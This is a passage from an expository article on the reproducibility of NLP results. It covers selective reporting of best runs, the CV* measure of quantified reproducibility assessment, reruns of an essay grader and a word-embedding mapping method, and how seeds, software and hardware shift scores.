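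Some paper pairs share a rerun paper or an original paper, so one can also give each of those a single vote.

| One vote for each | Lean worse | Lean better | Even | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper pair | 17 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| Rerun paper | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Original paper | 15 | 5 | 2 | 0.04 |

The best way to count depends on the suspected cause. Each original paper should count once if the original authors tend to publish flattering scores, while each rerun paper should count once if second teams tend to make mistakes. The figures fit the first explanation better, but one result of 0.04 among three ways of counting is weak evidence. Some systems are also classified on very little evidence. For example, the sentiment classifier by He and co-workers counts as leaning worse because its only score fell by less than 0.2 points.

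All three counts point in the same direction, so a modest lean towards worse scores remains the best guess.

### Do authors publish their best run?

Suppose the original authors train a system *k* times and publish the highest test score. A second team then trains it once under the same conditions. Each of the *k* + 1 runs is equally likely to be the best of them all, so the new run is the best with probability 1/(*k* + 1). Ignoring ties,

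P(rerun is worse) = *k* / (*k* + 1)

If a published score came from a single run, the probability that a rerun scores worse is 1/2. It rises to 2/3 if the published score was the best of two runs, and to 5/6 if it was the best of five. If every published score in the pool had been the best of five, about 363 of the 436 differing scores should have been worse, but only 258 (59%) were. That share would fit a mixture in which a little over a quarter of the published scores were the best of five and the rest came from single runs.

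How far the best run scores above the average depends on how much the runs vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. For the tagger's part-of-speech scores, that gap would be at most about a quarter of a point. It can be far larger on small tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points for language models run on sets of mathematics problems with different seeds, so the best of five runs would beat the average by about six points or more.

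Authors can select a lucky run without meaning to. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), a study of image recognition, points out that researchers who keep adjusting a model also keep drawing new random numbers, so the version they keep may just be a lucky one, even if none of the adjustments helps. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, write that researchers often ignore failed attempts, such as a run with an unlucky starting point.

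*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) found risky uses of seeds, such as training with a single fixed seed, in more than half of 85 NLP articles. Using a single seed makes the published score less reliable. But if researchers pick that seed without trying others, the score is as likely to be too low as too high, so reruns are no more likely to come out worse than better.

The formula also assumes that authors choose the run with the best test score. They are supposed to choose by the score on development data, and the run that does best there may do no better than average on the test. In *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, Reimers and Gurevych (2017) took a program by Guillaume Lample and co-workers that finds names in text and trained it with 41 different seeds. Development and test scores were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.23. The run with the best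 development score got 90.31 on the test, below the median of 90.81. Authors who choose by development score may therefore gain little or nothing on the test from picking their best run.

### Comparing a published score with many reruns

It takes many reruns, not just one worse one, to tell whether a published score was lucky, because a score from a selected run should lie near the top of the range of rerun scores. Reimers and Gurevych reran Lample's program and a rival by Xuezhe Ma and Eduard Hovy many times. Moore and Rayson (2018), in *Bringing replication and reproduction together with generalisability in NLP*, did the same for three versions of a system by Duyu Tang and co-workers that judges whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral about a particular person or thing.

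| System | Published F1 | Number of reruns | Typical rerun | Best rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 90.64 (median) | 91.00 |
| Lample and co-workers | 90.94 | 41 | 90.81 (median) | 91.14 |
| Tang and co-workers, LSTM | 64.70 | 30 | 60.69 (mean) | 64.34 |
| Tang and co-workers, TDLSTM | 69.00 | 30 | 65.63 (mean) | 67.04 |
| Tang and co-workers, TCLSTM | 69.50 | 30 | 65.23 (mean) | 67.66 |

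Lample's published score looks like an ordinary run, perhaps a slightly lucky one. The other four published scores are higher than every rerun. This suggests that they were the best of several runs, but the results are a little too extreme for that explanation to fit well. By the same reasoning as before, the best of *k* original runs beats all 86 new ones with probability *k*/(*k* + 86), which is only 5.5% for the best of five. Ma and Hovy may have selected from many more runs, but it is at least as likely that some other condition differed.

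Moore and Rayson describe how their rerun of Tang's system differed from the original. Tang's paper did not give the number of passes to make through the data, so they held back some of the training data to decide when to stop, which left less for training. They also skipped one setting because they did not understand its description. Either change could have lowered the scores of all 30 runs of each version.

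Reruns of Vajjala and Rama's essay grader tended to come out worse or better depending on who did them, which is evidence against a general habit of publishing lucky scores. If the original scores had been unusually lucky, all four reruns should have tended to come out worse. Two of them did, with 36 scores worse and 8 better in one, and 29 worse and 17 better in the other. The other two leaned the opposite way, with 17 worse and 26 better, and 20 worse and 24 better.

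Authors have more reason to report selectively on their main results than on their ablations, which are tests with some component of the system removed. Selective reporting should therefore make reruns come out worse more often for main results than for ablations. In the two reruns of Artetxe and co-workers' word embedding method, 15 of the 20 main scores that differed from the published ones were better, a slightly higher share than the 50 of 73 for ablations.

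More recent evidence of favourable selection comes from varying the wording of prompts, the instructions given to a model. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six models that turn text into embeddings on 11 datasets, using about 40 reasonable prompts for each. Most models' published scores were above the median for these prompts, but some scores for the BGE family of models were far below what most prompts gave. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen note that developers may report whichever prompt worked best during development, without intending to mislead. Because they changed the prompts on purpose, their results are evidence about how authors choose what to report, and only indirectly about reruns under the same conditions.

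### Mistakes and missing details

Reruns may also come out worse because the second team gets something wrong. Developers usually adjust a system until it works well, so most accidental changes will make it worse. If this is the main cause, several scores from the same rerun should fall together, the drops can be much larger than the normal variation between runs, and better information about the original system should shrink them. Bikel's parser fits this pattern, since its extra errors disappeared once Collins helped with the missing details. Khoe's tagger fits the first two parts, but nobody has checked whether the original training schedule would restore the scores.

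Wieling and colleagues always used the original code, but 22 of their 34 differing scores were worse, a slightly higher share than in the whole pool. One would expect a lower share, because reusing the original code leaves less to get wrong. The comparison is rough, since 28 of the 34 scores come from Gao and co-workers' system.

Inexperience does not clearly make reruns worse. In *NLP Reproducibility For All* (2023), students each retrained a published system on the original data. Their results were close to the published accuracy on average and did not vary significantly with experience.

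Sometimes a team rebuilding a system fills a gap in the published description with a choice that works better than the original. Moore and Rayson rebuilt Duy-Tin Vo and Yue Zhang's system for judging opinions in tweets, and all six scores that Belz and colleagues counted were better than the originals.

| Word lists used | Published accuracy | Rerun | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.72 | 66.81 | +1.09 |
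| NRC | 66.05 | 67.13 | +1.08 |
| HL | 67.24 | 68.61 | +1.37 |
| MPQA | 65.56 | 66.81 | +1.25 |
| MPQA and HL | 67.40 | 68.37 | +0.97 |
| All three | 67.30 | 68.23 | +0.93 |

The lists contain positive and negative words that help the system judge a tweet. Moore and Rayson rescaled the system's numerical inputs to a common range before training, a step Vo and Zhang's paper did not mention. The guide to the software Vo and Zhang used recommends this step, and leaving it out changed results by as much as a third. Vo and Zhang may have rescaled the inputs without saying so, in which case the gain came from something else. Moore and Rayson also had to decide how to handle tweets that mentioned their target more than once, and they suggest this choice may explain the small differences.

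All six scores rose by about one point, whatever the cause. They come from variants of one system, so they are no more independent than Khoe's 87 scores.

### What second teams look for and publish

A team that scores below the published result has reason to suspect a mistake and keep looking for it. A team that matches or beats the published score may stop there, even if its version also contains a mistake. This habit removes worse scores from the record and leaves better ones, so it cannot explain why reruns tend to score worse, and would hide part of that tendency. It should also produce a cluster of scores at or just above the published values.

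Khoe's decision not to contact Bohnet and colleagues had the opposite effect, since their help might have turned some of the 78 worse scores into matches or better ones. Because the tagger accounts for so many of the pooled scores, this decision may have affected the overall split more than the habits of all the other teams.

Teams may also find a failure to reach a well-known score more worth reporting than a rerun that slightly exceeds it, which would skew published reruns toward worse scores. This effect should be weaker in REPROLANG, which judged submissions by how teams had carried out the rerun. No one has compared published reruns with those that teams abandoned or kept to themselves, so the size of the effect is unknown, both in REPROLANG and elsewhere.

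### The comparison with psychology

Belz and colleagues write that the tendency for reruns to score worse resembles the findings of the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers who repeated published psychology experiments and reported the results in 2015. The resemblance is limited because the psychologists collected new data.

If journals prefer striking results, they will publish many experiments in which the participants happened to show an unusually large effect, and the effect will tend to shrink when someone repeats the experiment with new participants. But a rerun of an NLP system normally uses the same test set. If the system scored well partly because that test set happened to suit it, the rerun benefits in the same way. Only luck in the run itself, such as a favourable seed, can disappear.

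Belz and colleagues expected systems to score lower on new data. Three of the teams that reran the essay grader also tested it on other collections of essays, and it did worse on all of them. The two teams that worked on word embeddings got mostly better scores than the published ones under the same conditions. When they tried the method on new language pairs, such as English with Estonian or Polish, it scored lower or failed to find a solution. Those languages may be harder to match with English, so these drops don't necessarily mean that the original scores were lucky.

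## How large the differences are and how closeness is measured

When a rerun's score differs from the published one, the difference is usually less than 5%. Belz and colleagues calculated each difference in the 2021 pool as a percentage of the original score. Among the pairs that differed, about three-fifths did so by more than 1% in either direction, and about a quarter by more than 5%.

| Difference from the published score | Approximate share of completed pairs |
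|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Up to 1% | 34% |
| Between 1% and 5% | 30% |
| More than 5% | 21% |

Belz and colleagues left out pairs in which either score was zero, along with four very large increases. A percentage change from zero is undefined, but a fall to zero is a change of −100%, the largest possible drop. Large differences are therefore probably a little more common than the table shows.

A slide from their talk gives the share of differences above 1% as 40% instead of 60%, most likely because it shows the share below 1% by mistake. The individual studies also fit 60% better. The essay grader accounts for 177 of the 436 differences. A later paper lists the scores for 44 of the grader's pairs, and 33 of those differ by more than 1%. At that rate, the grader would contribute about 133 differences above 1%, and Khoe's tagger adds roughly ten. If the total were 40%, or 174 differences,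 only about 31 would be left for all the other studies. The reruns of Gao and co-workers' system and those by Moore and Rayson probably produced more than 31 between them.

The differences varied widely in size even in REPROLANG, where reviewers checked every rerun. In one rerun of Artetxe and co-workers' word embedding method, the main scores stayed within 0.3 points of the published ones, but some ablation scores rose by as much as 6.9 points. One score fell by 9 points in a rerun of Jonathan Rotsztejn and co-workers' program for classifying relations between terms in scientific papers.

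### What percentage change hides

A difference of one point (0.01) is a change of 1.1% if the published score is 0.95, but 5% if it is 0.20. Systems with low scores therefore seem to reproduce worse, even if their scores move by the same number of points.

Mixing accuracies with error rates distorts the comparison much more. The review reports that two reruns of Collins's parser made 11% and 16.7% more errors than the original. Suppose the original parser had been right 90% of the time. With 11% more errors, its error rate would rise from 10% to 11.1% and its accuracy would fall from 90% to 88.9%, a relative drop of 1.2%. The second rerun's accuracy would be 1.9% lower than the original's. Both reruns would count among the large differences if measured by errors, but among the small ones if measured by accuracy.

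Percentage change also depends on which score came first. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 is a rise of 20%, but going from 0.60 to 0.50 is a fall of 17%. A fall cannot exceed 100%, whereas a rise has no limit, which may be why all four outliers were increases.

### Quantified reproducibility assessment

Other sciences have no standard measure of closeness that NLP could adopt. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (Heyard, Pawel and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers therefore use many different ones.

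In 2021, Belz proposed a method for NLP that follows the metrological definitions, later named quantified reproducibility assessment (QRA). For scores that already exist, it has five steps:

1. Choose one system and one evaluation measure.
2. List the conditions that are known for every run, such as code, training, test set and scoring script, and note where they differ.
3. Collect all the scores, including the original one.
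4. Calculate how far the scores spread.
5. Report the spread together with the conditions.

QRA measures how much the scores vary as a group and does not treat the published score as the correct value.

Researchers who have not yet done any reruns can use a longer version. They first repeat the evaluation with every known condition held constant to measure the baseline spread in scores. If the spread is larger than they want, they look for a condition they overlooked, hold that constant too, and try again. Then they change one or more conditions, and the increase in spread over the baseline estimates the effect of the change.

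Belz illustrates the idea with seven weighings of a torc, an ancient neck ring in the British Museum. Two early readings gave 92 g and a third, from 2012, gave 87.2 g. In 2021 staff weighed the torc twice on a pocket scale, getting 87.47 g and 87.37 g, and twice on a bench scale, getting 88.1 g both times. The spread, measured as CV*, is 2.61 for all seven readings, 0.52 for the four from 2021, 0.11 for the two on the pocket scale, and 0 for the two on the bench scale. The largest difference probably comes from a change in the torc rather than from the scales, since conservators removed dirt and corrosion from it in 1991.

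Belz, Popović and Mille (2022), in *Quantified Reproducibility Assessment of NLP Results*, applied QRA to 18 combinations of a system and an evaluation measure, with 116 scores in all.

### How to calculate CV*

The ordinary coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It has no unit, so it is the same whether a paper prints an accuracy as 0.91 or as 91. For small samples it tends to come out too low, and most NLP systems have only two to four comparable scores. CV* corrects for this in two places:

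CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / |m|

Here n is the number of scores, m is their mean, and s* is a corrected standard deviation:

s* = s / c₄(n), where c₄(n) = √(2/(n − 1)) × Γ(n/2) / Γ((n − 1)/2)

Here s is the usual sample standard deviation, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With two scores, c₄ is 0.798, because the sample standard deviation of two random values averages about 80% of the true one. With eight scores, c₄ is 0.965, so the correction almost disappears. The factor 1 + 1/(4n) falls from 1.125 for two scores to 1.031 for eight.

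A part-of-speech tagger for Alsatian provides a simple example. Pierre Magistry and co-workers published an accuracy of 0.91, and a later team that included Magistry got 0.87. (Belz and colleagues' review lists this rerun under both same and varied conditions.)

m = (0.91 + 0.87) / 2 = 0.89

s = 0.04 / √2 = 0.0283

s* = 0.0283 / 0.798 = 0.0354

CV* = 100 × 1.125 × 0.0354 / 0.89 = 4.48

The uncorrected coefficient of variation would be 3.18. For any two scores, the constants combine to almost exactly 1:

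CV* = 99.7 × |v₁ − v₂| / m

For two scores, CV* is the difference between them as a percentage of their mean. It is nearly the same as the percentage change (−4.4% here), except that it does not depend on which score came first and does not show whether the rerun was better or worse.

CV* has the same problem with error rates. The tagger's error rate rose from 0.09 to 0.13, and CV* is very different when calculated from those figures than from the corresponding accuracies.

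| | Original | Rerun | Percentage change | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.91 | 0.87 | −4.4% | 4.5 |
| Error rate | 0.09 | 0.13 | +44% | 36 |

Both rows describe the same two runs. CV* values are therefore comparable only if everyone reports the same side of the scale.

CV* also depends on where a rating scale starts, so Belz shifts all scales to start at zero before calculating it. Chris van der Lee and colleagues had 20 people rate the clarity of automatically written Dutch football reports from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.64. When Simon Mille and colleagues repeated the evaluation with other raters, the average was 6.30. CV* for these two averages is 10.98. On a scale from 0 to 6, the difference between them would be the same, but their mean would be one point lower and CV* would be 13.19.

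Two scores give little indication of where a third would fall. For the clarity ratings, the 95% confidence interval of the standard deviation runs from −2.75 to 3.92, although a standard deviation cannot be negative. If scores follow a bell curve, an estimate of s* from two of them is less than half the true value 31% of the time and more than double it 11% of the time. Belz recommends at least three scores. Most systems in the 2021 pool have only one rerun, so their CV* would describe little beyond the two existing scores.

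### Four reruns of one essay grader

Vajjala and Rama's program, which grades essays by people learning German, Italian or Czech, is the best test of these measures because four REPROLANG teams reran it. Of each team's 46 scores, 11 were for graders trained on all three languages together, 27 for graders trained and tested on the same language, and eight for graders trained on one language and tested on another. Seven of the 184 scores matched the published ones exactly, and none of the seven came from graders trained on all three languages.

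REPROLANG's organisers let the teams judge their own success. According to Belz and colleagues' review, all four teams reported similarly large deviations, but only Cristina Arhiliuc and co-workers called their rerun unsuccessful. The 44 multilingual scores that seem to have entered the pool allow a closer comparison.

| Team | Better | Worse | Mean change, ignoring sign | Median change, ignoring sign |
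|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arhiliuc and co-workers | 0 | 11 | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| Yves Bestgen | 6 | 5 | 11.7% | 0.6% |
| Eva Huber and Çağrı Çöltekin | 3 | 8 | 13.7% | 6.2% |
| Andrew Caines and Paula Buttery | 9 | 2 | 22.4% | 3.3% |

Arhiliuc and co-workers, the team that declared failure, came closest to the published scores by the mean, but by the median they did almost as badly as Huber and Çöltekin and far worse than Bestgen. They were also the only team whose 11 scores were all lower than the published ones, which may have influenced their verdict.

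The two averages disagree because of a few very large changes. Three of the 11 graders use logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and their scores rose by 15% to 55% in every rerun except Arhiliuc and co-workers'. The other three teams reported a fault in the scoring code of one of these graders, the one that only counts words. That fault may explain its rise and may also have affected the other two graders. If so, Arhiliuc and co-workers' mean is low partly because they repeated the mistake. Without these three graders, all of Bestgen's scores in the table are within 1.2% of the published ones.

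The 2022 paper by Belz and colleagues gives CV* for all 11 multilingual graders, using eight scores for each. Five of the 11 are copies of other graders, except that they also receive the language of the essay as input. Adding this input changed CV* by little more than one, so the table omits these five.

| What the grader uses | Published score | Seven rerun scores | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences of parts of speech | 0.726 | 0.680 to 0.732 | 3.8 |
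| Grammatical relations between words | 0.703 | 0.650 to 0.711 | 4.5 |
| Sequences of words | 0.721 | 0.603 to 0.740 | 10.6 |
| Number of words | 0.428 | 0.426 to 0.600 | 14.6 |
| Word and character embeddings | 0.693 | 0.391 to 0.692 | 17.0 |
| Length, vocabulary, errors and similar features | 0.449 | 0.433 to 0.698 | 17.1 |

Belz and colleagues conclude that graders using grammatical information reproduce particularly well and graders using embeddings particularly badly. The second conclusion depends on one score. Caines and Buttery got 0.659 for the embeddings when they ran the original code, but 0.391 when they wrote their own version in R. Without the R score, CV* for the embeddings falls from 17.0 to 2.5, which is lower, and therefore better, than for any other kind of grader.

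The review's counts of better and worse scores fit this R version, not Caines and Buttery's run of the original code, which gave three better scores and eight worse. The tendency towards better multilingual scores in their rerun therefore comes from the rewritten program.

CV* can also hide a pattern in the scores. For the grader that uses sequences of words, four reruns gave scores between 0.603 and 0.606, and the other three gave scores between 0.720 and 0.740. The mean of these seven scores and the published 0.721 is 0.667, which is not close to any of them. Using the same code, data and random seed, Bestgen got 0.606 on a Mac and 0.720, almost the published score, in a Docker container.

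Caines and Buttery's run of the original code agrees even more closely with Bestgen's run on the Mac. The two sets of scores are identical to three decimals for nine of the 11 multilingual graders, although neither set matches any published score. Counting only matches with the published scores therefore makes the program look far more erratic than it was.

### Do more similar runs give more similar scores?

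If QRA works as intended, runs that share more conditions should have a lower CV*. In *QRA++*, Belz tested this on the eight sets of essay-grader scores. Mean CV* was 8.7 for the four sets that shared the same test data and random seed, and 14.9 for the four that differed in both.

The gap is in the expected direction, but most of it again comes from the R version, which is in the second group. Without the two graders that use embeddings, the means are about 10.2 and 12.3, so the gap shrinks from six points to two. This is weak evidence that shared data and seeds matter for this program, because each group has only four sets and several conditions change at once.

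*QRA++* (2025) lists CV* values for the same eight experiments as the 2022 paper, but most of them differ from the earlier values, by up to half a point. For the grader that counts words, *QRA++* lists 14.34, while the 2022 paper lists 14.63. Calculating CV* from the scores printed in 2022 gives 14.63.

A text simplification program by Sergiu Nisioi and co-workers provides a cleaner comparison, because some teams rescored its original output while others generated new output. Belz, Popović and Mille calculated CV* separately for the two cases, using BLEU and SARI scores. SARI is based on the words a system adds, keeps and deletes.

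| What changed between runs | CV* for SARI | CV* for BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Same output, scored again | 0 | 0.8 |
| New output from the same code | 3.1 | 2.2 |

All three teams got a SARI of 30.65 from the original output, but their BLEU scores for the same sentences ranged from 84.20 to 85.60 because the scoring scripts differed. Generating new output added more variation than changing the script did. For a second version of the program, which also used a separate tool for word embeddings, new output raised CV* for BLEU to 6.6.

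### Students who retrained published systems

A larger experiment, reported in *NLP Reproducibility For All*, found closer agreement. In it, 93 students on an introductory NLP course each retrained one of three published systems, with 29 to 34 students per system. One system identified when events happened, one matched the steps of similar recipes, and one classified statements by whether they agreed with a table. On average, the students came within 3% of the published accuracy. For the event-timing system, which had a published accuracy of 76.6%, that is about 2.3 percentage points.

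The course staff had chosen these systems because they had already reproduced the results. They started with 24 papers from leading NLP conferences, all with public code and data, and allowed two hours to set up each system and four hours to run it on a single graphics processor. Only four papers passed, and the staff dropped one because it took much less time than the others. Papers were often rejected because the staff's scores differed from the published ones, which partly explains why the students' scores were close.

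Some of the remaining 20 papers describe systems that needed more than four hours of training, so not all 20 are failures to reproduce. The students' results show that many people can get close to a published score once someone has confirmed that the code, instructions and computing environment work together.

### What counts as close

Acceptable values of CV* differ widely between fields. Belz cites typical values below 10 for tests of enzymes, 20 to 50 for tests on living cells, and more than 300 for measurements of how much virus a sample contains. NLP would have to establish its own ranges over time.

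In *QRA++*, Belz made a first attempt at setting limits, suggesting that a CV* below about 1 is good for automatic scores and below about 12 is good for human ratings. These limits apply only when both teams evaluate the same output under the same conditions, so they do not cover retrained systems, which make up much of the 2021 pool. For two scores, a CV* of 1 is almost the same as a difference of 1%, so about half of the completed pairs in the pool would meet the limit of 1 anyway.

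CV* can exceed the limit of 1 even when the output is the same. When teams used different scripts to score identical sentences from Nisioi and co-workers' second program, the BLEU scores had a CV* of 1.3.

### Human ratings and QRA++

New raters can use a five-point scale differently from the original raters and still agree with them about which system is best. *QRA++* therefore extends QRA from single scores to four kinds of result.

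| Kind of result | Example | Measure of closeness |
|---|---|---|
| A single score | One system's average rating | CV* |
| A set of scores | Average ratings of several systems | Correlation between the sets |
| Labels | Errors that raters marked in a text | Statistics of agreement between raters |
| A finding | System A scores higher than system B | P, the share of system pairs that come out in the same order |

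When Lorandi and Belz reran the text generators, they also limited findings to which of two systems scored better. This makes findings comparable across papers but ignores how large or statistically reliable a difference is.

A repeated evaluation can score badly on one of the four measures and well on another. Tal August and colleagues asked people to rate the fluency of scientific definitions from three systems, and two other teams repeated the evaluation. CV* was between 20 and 31, well above Belz's limit of 12, but the systems ranked in the same order in all three evaluations, so P was 1.

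Saadia Gabriel and co-workers collected ratings of texts that three systems generated about readers' reactions to news headlines. In the repeat evaluation, CV* averaged 10.5 for whether the texts were socially and politically acceptable, and two of the three pairs of systems kept their order. For overall quality, CV* averaged 44.8 and all three pairs reversed. A single average for the whole study would be 27.7, which is far from both values.

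Three systems can be ranked in six orders, so two random rankings would match completely one time in six and be exact reverses equally often. A complete match or reversal between two evaluations is therefore not strong evidence by itself. The fluency result is more convincing, because three random rankings would all agree only one time in 36.

Most such reruns come from a series of shared tasks on repeating human evaluations, called ReproGen in 2021 and 2022 and ReproNLP since 2023. The rerun of the football reports was part of the first task. In the 2025 round, the readability ratings fell from 4.71 to 3.85. This gives a CV* of about 26 if the five-point scale starts at 1, which is more than twice Belz's limit for human ratings.

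But human ratings sometimes vary less than automatic scores. The people who rated the football reports also guessed which team's supporters each report was written for. They were right 91% of the time in the original evaluation and 97% in the repeat, which gives a CV* of 6.1. Four of the six kinds of essay grader had higher values, although their scoring was automatic. The comparison favours the human evaluation, because both groups of raters read the same reports, whereas the essay graders were retrained in different computing environments.

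## Why retrained systems give different scores

Any step from downloading the system to running the scoring script can make a second team's score differ from the published one. One word embedding method, which accounts for 102 of the completed pairs in the 2021 pool, is a good example to follow through these steps because its code is public and two REPROLANG teams reran it.

*A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2018) presents a program that matches words across two languages, such as English and Italian, without a bilingual dictionary. It starts with embeddings for each language and a rough guess at which words correspond. It then rotates the two sets of embeddings to bring the guessed pairs close together, pairs each word with its nearest neighbour in the other language, and repeats both steps until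 the result stops improving. The score is the percentage of test words it translates correctly.

In *A Robust Self-Learning Method for Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Mappings of Word Embeddings*, Garneau, Godbout and colleagues (2020) ran the released code. In *A Closer Look on Unsupervised Cross-lingual Word Embeddings Mapping*, Pluciński, Lango and Zimniewicz (2020) wrote their own version and consulted the released code where the original paper was unclear. Of the 102 scores, nine match the published ones, 65 are better and 28 are worse.

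### Missing settings and code

Garneau and colleagues first had to work out which software libraries the program needed, because the release did not list them. They then used the setting named after the conference where the method had appeared, and their accuracies were 5 to 7 percentage points below the published figures. Eventually they found that this setting left out a correction called CSLS. Some words, known as hubs, are close to many words in the other language, so a plain nearest-neighbour search picks them too often. CSLS subtracts each word's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language, which makes hubs less likely to be picked. With CSLS switched on, the average accuracy for each of the four language pairs was within 0.3 points of the published figure.

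The release also had no scripts for the ablations. The paper gives an accuracy of 0% for the program without CSLS, but Garneau and colleagues got averages between 26.9% and 42.8%. Pluciński and colleagues also found that the program worked without CSLS, and could not explain the discrepancy. According to Garneau and colleagues, the original authors had reported a bug in their code for this test. The reruns are therefore more trustworthy than the published score, and CSLS helps but is not essential.

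Another ablation replaced the program's first guess with a random dictionary. The code for this was missing too, so Garneau and colleagues tried two plausible versions. Artetxe and colleagues had reported that no run succeeded, but between 10% and 40% of the new runs did, usually with about the same accuracy as the full program.

Without the original code, a second team has to guess much more. Bikel's rebuilt version of Collins's parser made 11% more errors until Collins helped, so the extra errors came from details that Collins had not published. These details were not obvious to other specialists either, as Daniel Gildea's rebuild of another version of the parser three years earlier had made 16.7% more errors.

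*Offspring from Reproduction Problems* (Fokkens, van Erp and colleagues, 2013) describes van Erp's rerun of Freire's system for named-entity recognition, or finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. Freire gave feedback on the rerun and became a co-author of the paper, but the F-score remained 20 points below the published score. That gap is far larger than the usual variation between training runs, so some important condition must have differed.

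*Offspring from Reproduction Problems* identifies five aspects of experiments that can change the outcome and that papers usually leave out. Reimers and Gurevych summarise them as preprocessing, the experimental setup (including how the data is split), component versions, the exact implementation of features, and the treatment of ties.

Such details matter even for a program that involves no training or randomness. Crane (2018), in *Questionable Answers in Question Answering Research*, tested a formula that ranks sentences by how likely they are to answer a question. It adds up weights for the words that the question and the sentence share, giving rare words higher weights. Average precision, which is higher when correct answers appear nearer the top of the ranking, was 0.701 for Crane's version on a standard dataset, while Wen-tau Yih and co-workers had reported 0.653 for the same method.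 Crane does not explain the difference, but the formula depends on choices such as which common words to ignore and which documents to count words in.

### Data and preprocessing

Artetxe and co-workers' program uses only the first 20,000 words in each embedding file during most of its training, on the assumption that the file lists the most frequent words first. Many files do, but Pluciński and colleagues note that the original paper does not state this requirement clearly. With an alphabetical file, the program would train on an arbitrary selection of words.

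Pluciński and colleagues also had to look in the code for the number of embeddings used in testing, which was 200,000. They could not tell whether the published accuracies came from the training part of each dictionary, the test part or both. Any of these was possible because the method never uses the dictionary in training. They chose the test part because it gave accuracies close to the published ones. That choice was probably correct, but it means they used the published scores to decide how to test whether those scores could be reproduced.

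Some data may also be hard to get. Garneau and colleagues left out one of the original tables because they had no access to its dataset, though Pluciński and colleagues were able to download that dataset separately. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* cites a text mining study by Daniel Dakota and Sandra Kübler in which missing information about datasets caused 80% of the failed reproductions.

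### Random seeds

Neural networks learn through many small changes to their parameters, each meant to reduce the error on the training data. Training tends to end near a local minimum, where no small change reduces the error. A network has many local minima, and some work better than others on new data. Which one it reaches depends on the random starting values, the order of the examples, and often on dropout, which temporarily switches off random parts of the network during training.

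Reimers and Gurevych measured the effect of the random seed in 2017, when recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, were the leading approach to many NLP tasks. They reran the programs by Ma and Hovy and by Lample and co-workers, changing only the seed, and each program's best and worst F1 scores were about one point apart. Ma and Hovy had reported a score 0.27 points higher than Lample's and concluded that their program was significantly better, but across the reruns Lample's program tended to score higher and its scores varied less.

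Reimers and Gurevych then built their own recurrent network and chose 1,830 random combinations of settings for it, spread over five tasks. They trained each combination twice, with different seeds, and compared the two scores.

| Task | Median difference (points) | Difference exceeded in 5% of cases | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.17 | 0.78 | 1.55 |
| Dividing sentences into phrases | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
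| Named entities | 0.38 | 1.08 | 2.59 |
| All mentions of entities, including phrases such as "U.S. president" | 0.72 | 2.10 | 8.23 |
| Events | 0.43 | 1.23 | 1.73 |

In named entity recognition, the median difference in scores between two random seeds was larger than Ma and Hovy's published lead. The largest differences are rare, though. The settings were also chosen at random, so a carefully tuned system may vary less.

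Artetxe and co-workers' program also uses random numbers. To avoid getting stuck with a poor dictionary, it starts by ignoring a random 90% of the similarities between words and gradually takes more of them into account. Garneau and colleagues think this randomness is the most likely reason their main scores differed slightly from the published ones.

One of the ablations suggests that this randomness is only part of the reason scores differ. With it switched off, each team's best accuracy was the same as its average, so repeated runs seem to have given the same result. But the two teams still got different scores from each other for most languages.

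| English paired with | Published accuracy without randomness | Garneau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| German | 48.1 | 48.1 |
| Spanish | 37.8 | 38.1 |
| Italian | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Finnish | 0.3 | 0.1 |

These differences are about as large as those for the full program. Something else, such as the software or hardware, must have contributed.

Randomness helps explain why so many of the scores rose. Artetxe and colleagues ran each test ten times and reported the average and best accuracy. Garneau and colleagues ran each test 25 times. Even if nothing else changes, the best of 25 runs will beat the best of ten about 71% of the time (25/35). One large rise, in an ablation for Finnish, came instead from failures in the original runs. Two of the ten failed completely and pulled the average down to 24.9%. None of the 25 new runs failed, and their average was 32.0%.

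Pluciński and colleagues also got higher scores than the original authors in most cases (ten of the 14 main scores), although both teams used ten runs. The 14 scores are the best and average accuracies for only seven language pairs, so the imbalance could easily be chance.

The method is more reproducible than it looks from the low number of exact matches. Nearly all of the main scores in both reruns are within one point of the published ones. None of Pluciński and colleagues' main scores match exactly, but both their scores and the published ones are given to two decimals. If both were rounded to one decimal, as in Garneau and colleagues' tables, two of the eight scores that both teams reproduced would match, the same number that Garneau and colleagues got.

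### Software and hardware

Rounding makes the order of calculations matter. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real computers keep many more digits, but training involves an enormous number of additions, and a tiny early difference can lead a network to a different local minimum.

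Crane tested how much the computing environment affects scores, using a small neural network that picks out sentences that answer a question. Crane kept the network's settings fixed and changed one part of the environment at a time, running most of the tests in Docker containers. The tests used two datasets, TrecQA with 100 test questions and WikiQA with 243.

| What changed | Average precision, TrecQA | Average precision, WikiQA |
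|---|---|---|
| Nothing (PyTorch 0.1.12, Intel processor and maths library, one thread) | 0.7495 | 0.6732 |
| Another version of the system's own code | 0.6713 | 0.5543 |
| PyTorch 0.2.0 | 0.7234 | 0.6773 |
| OpenBLAS maths library | 0.7307 | 0.6773 |
| AMD processor | 0.7487 | 0.6772 |
| Four threads | 0.7477 | 0.6771 |

PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, can split a calculation into threads, which are parts that a processor runs at the same time. With more threads, the processor groups the additions differently.

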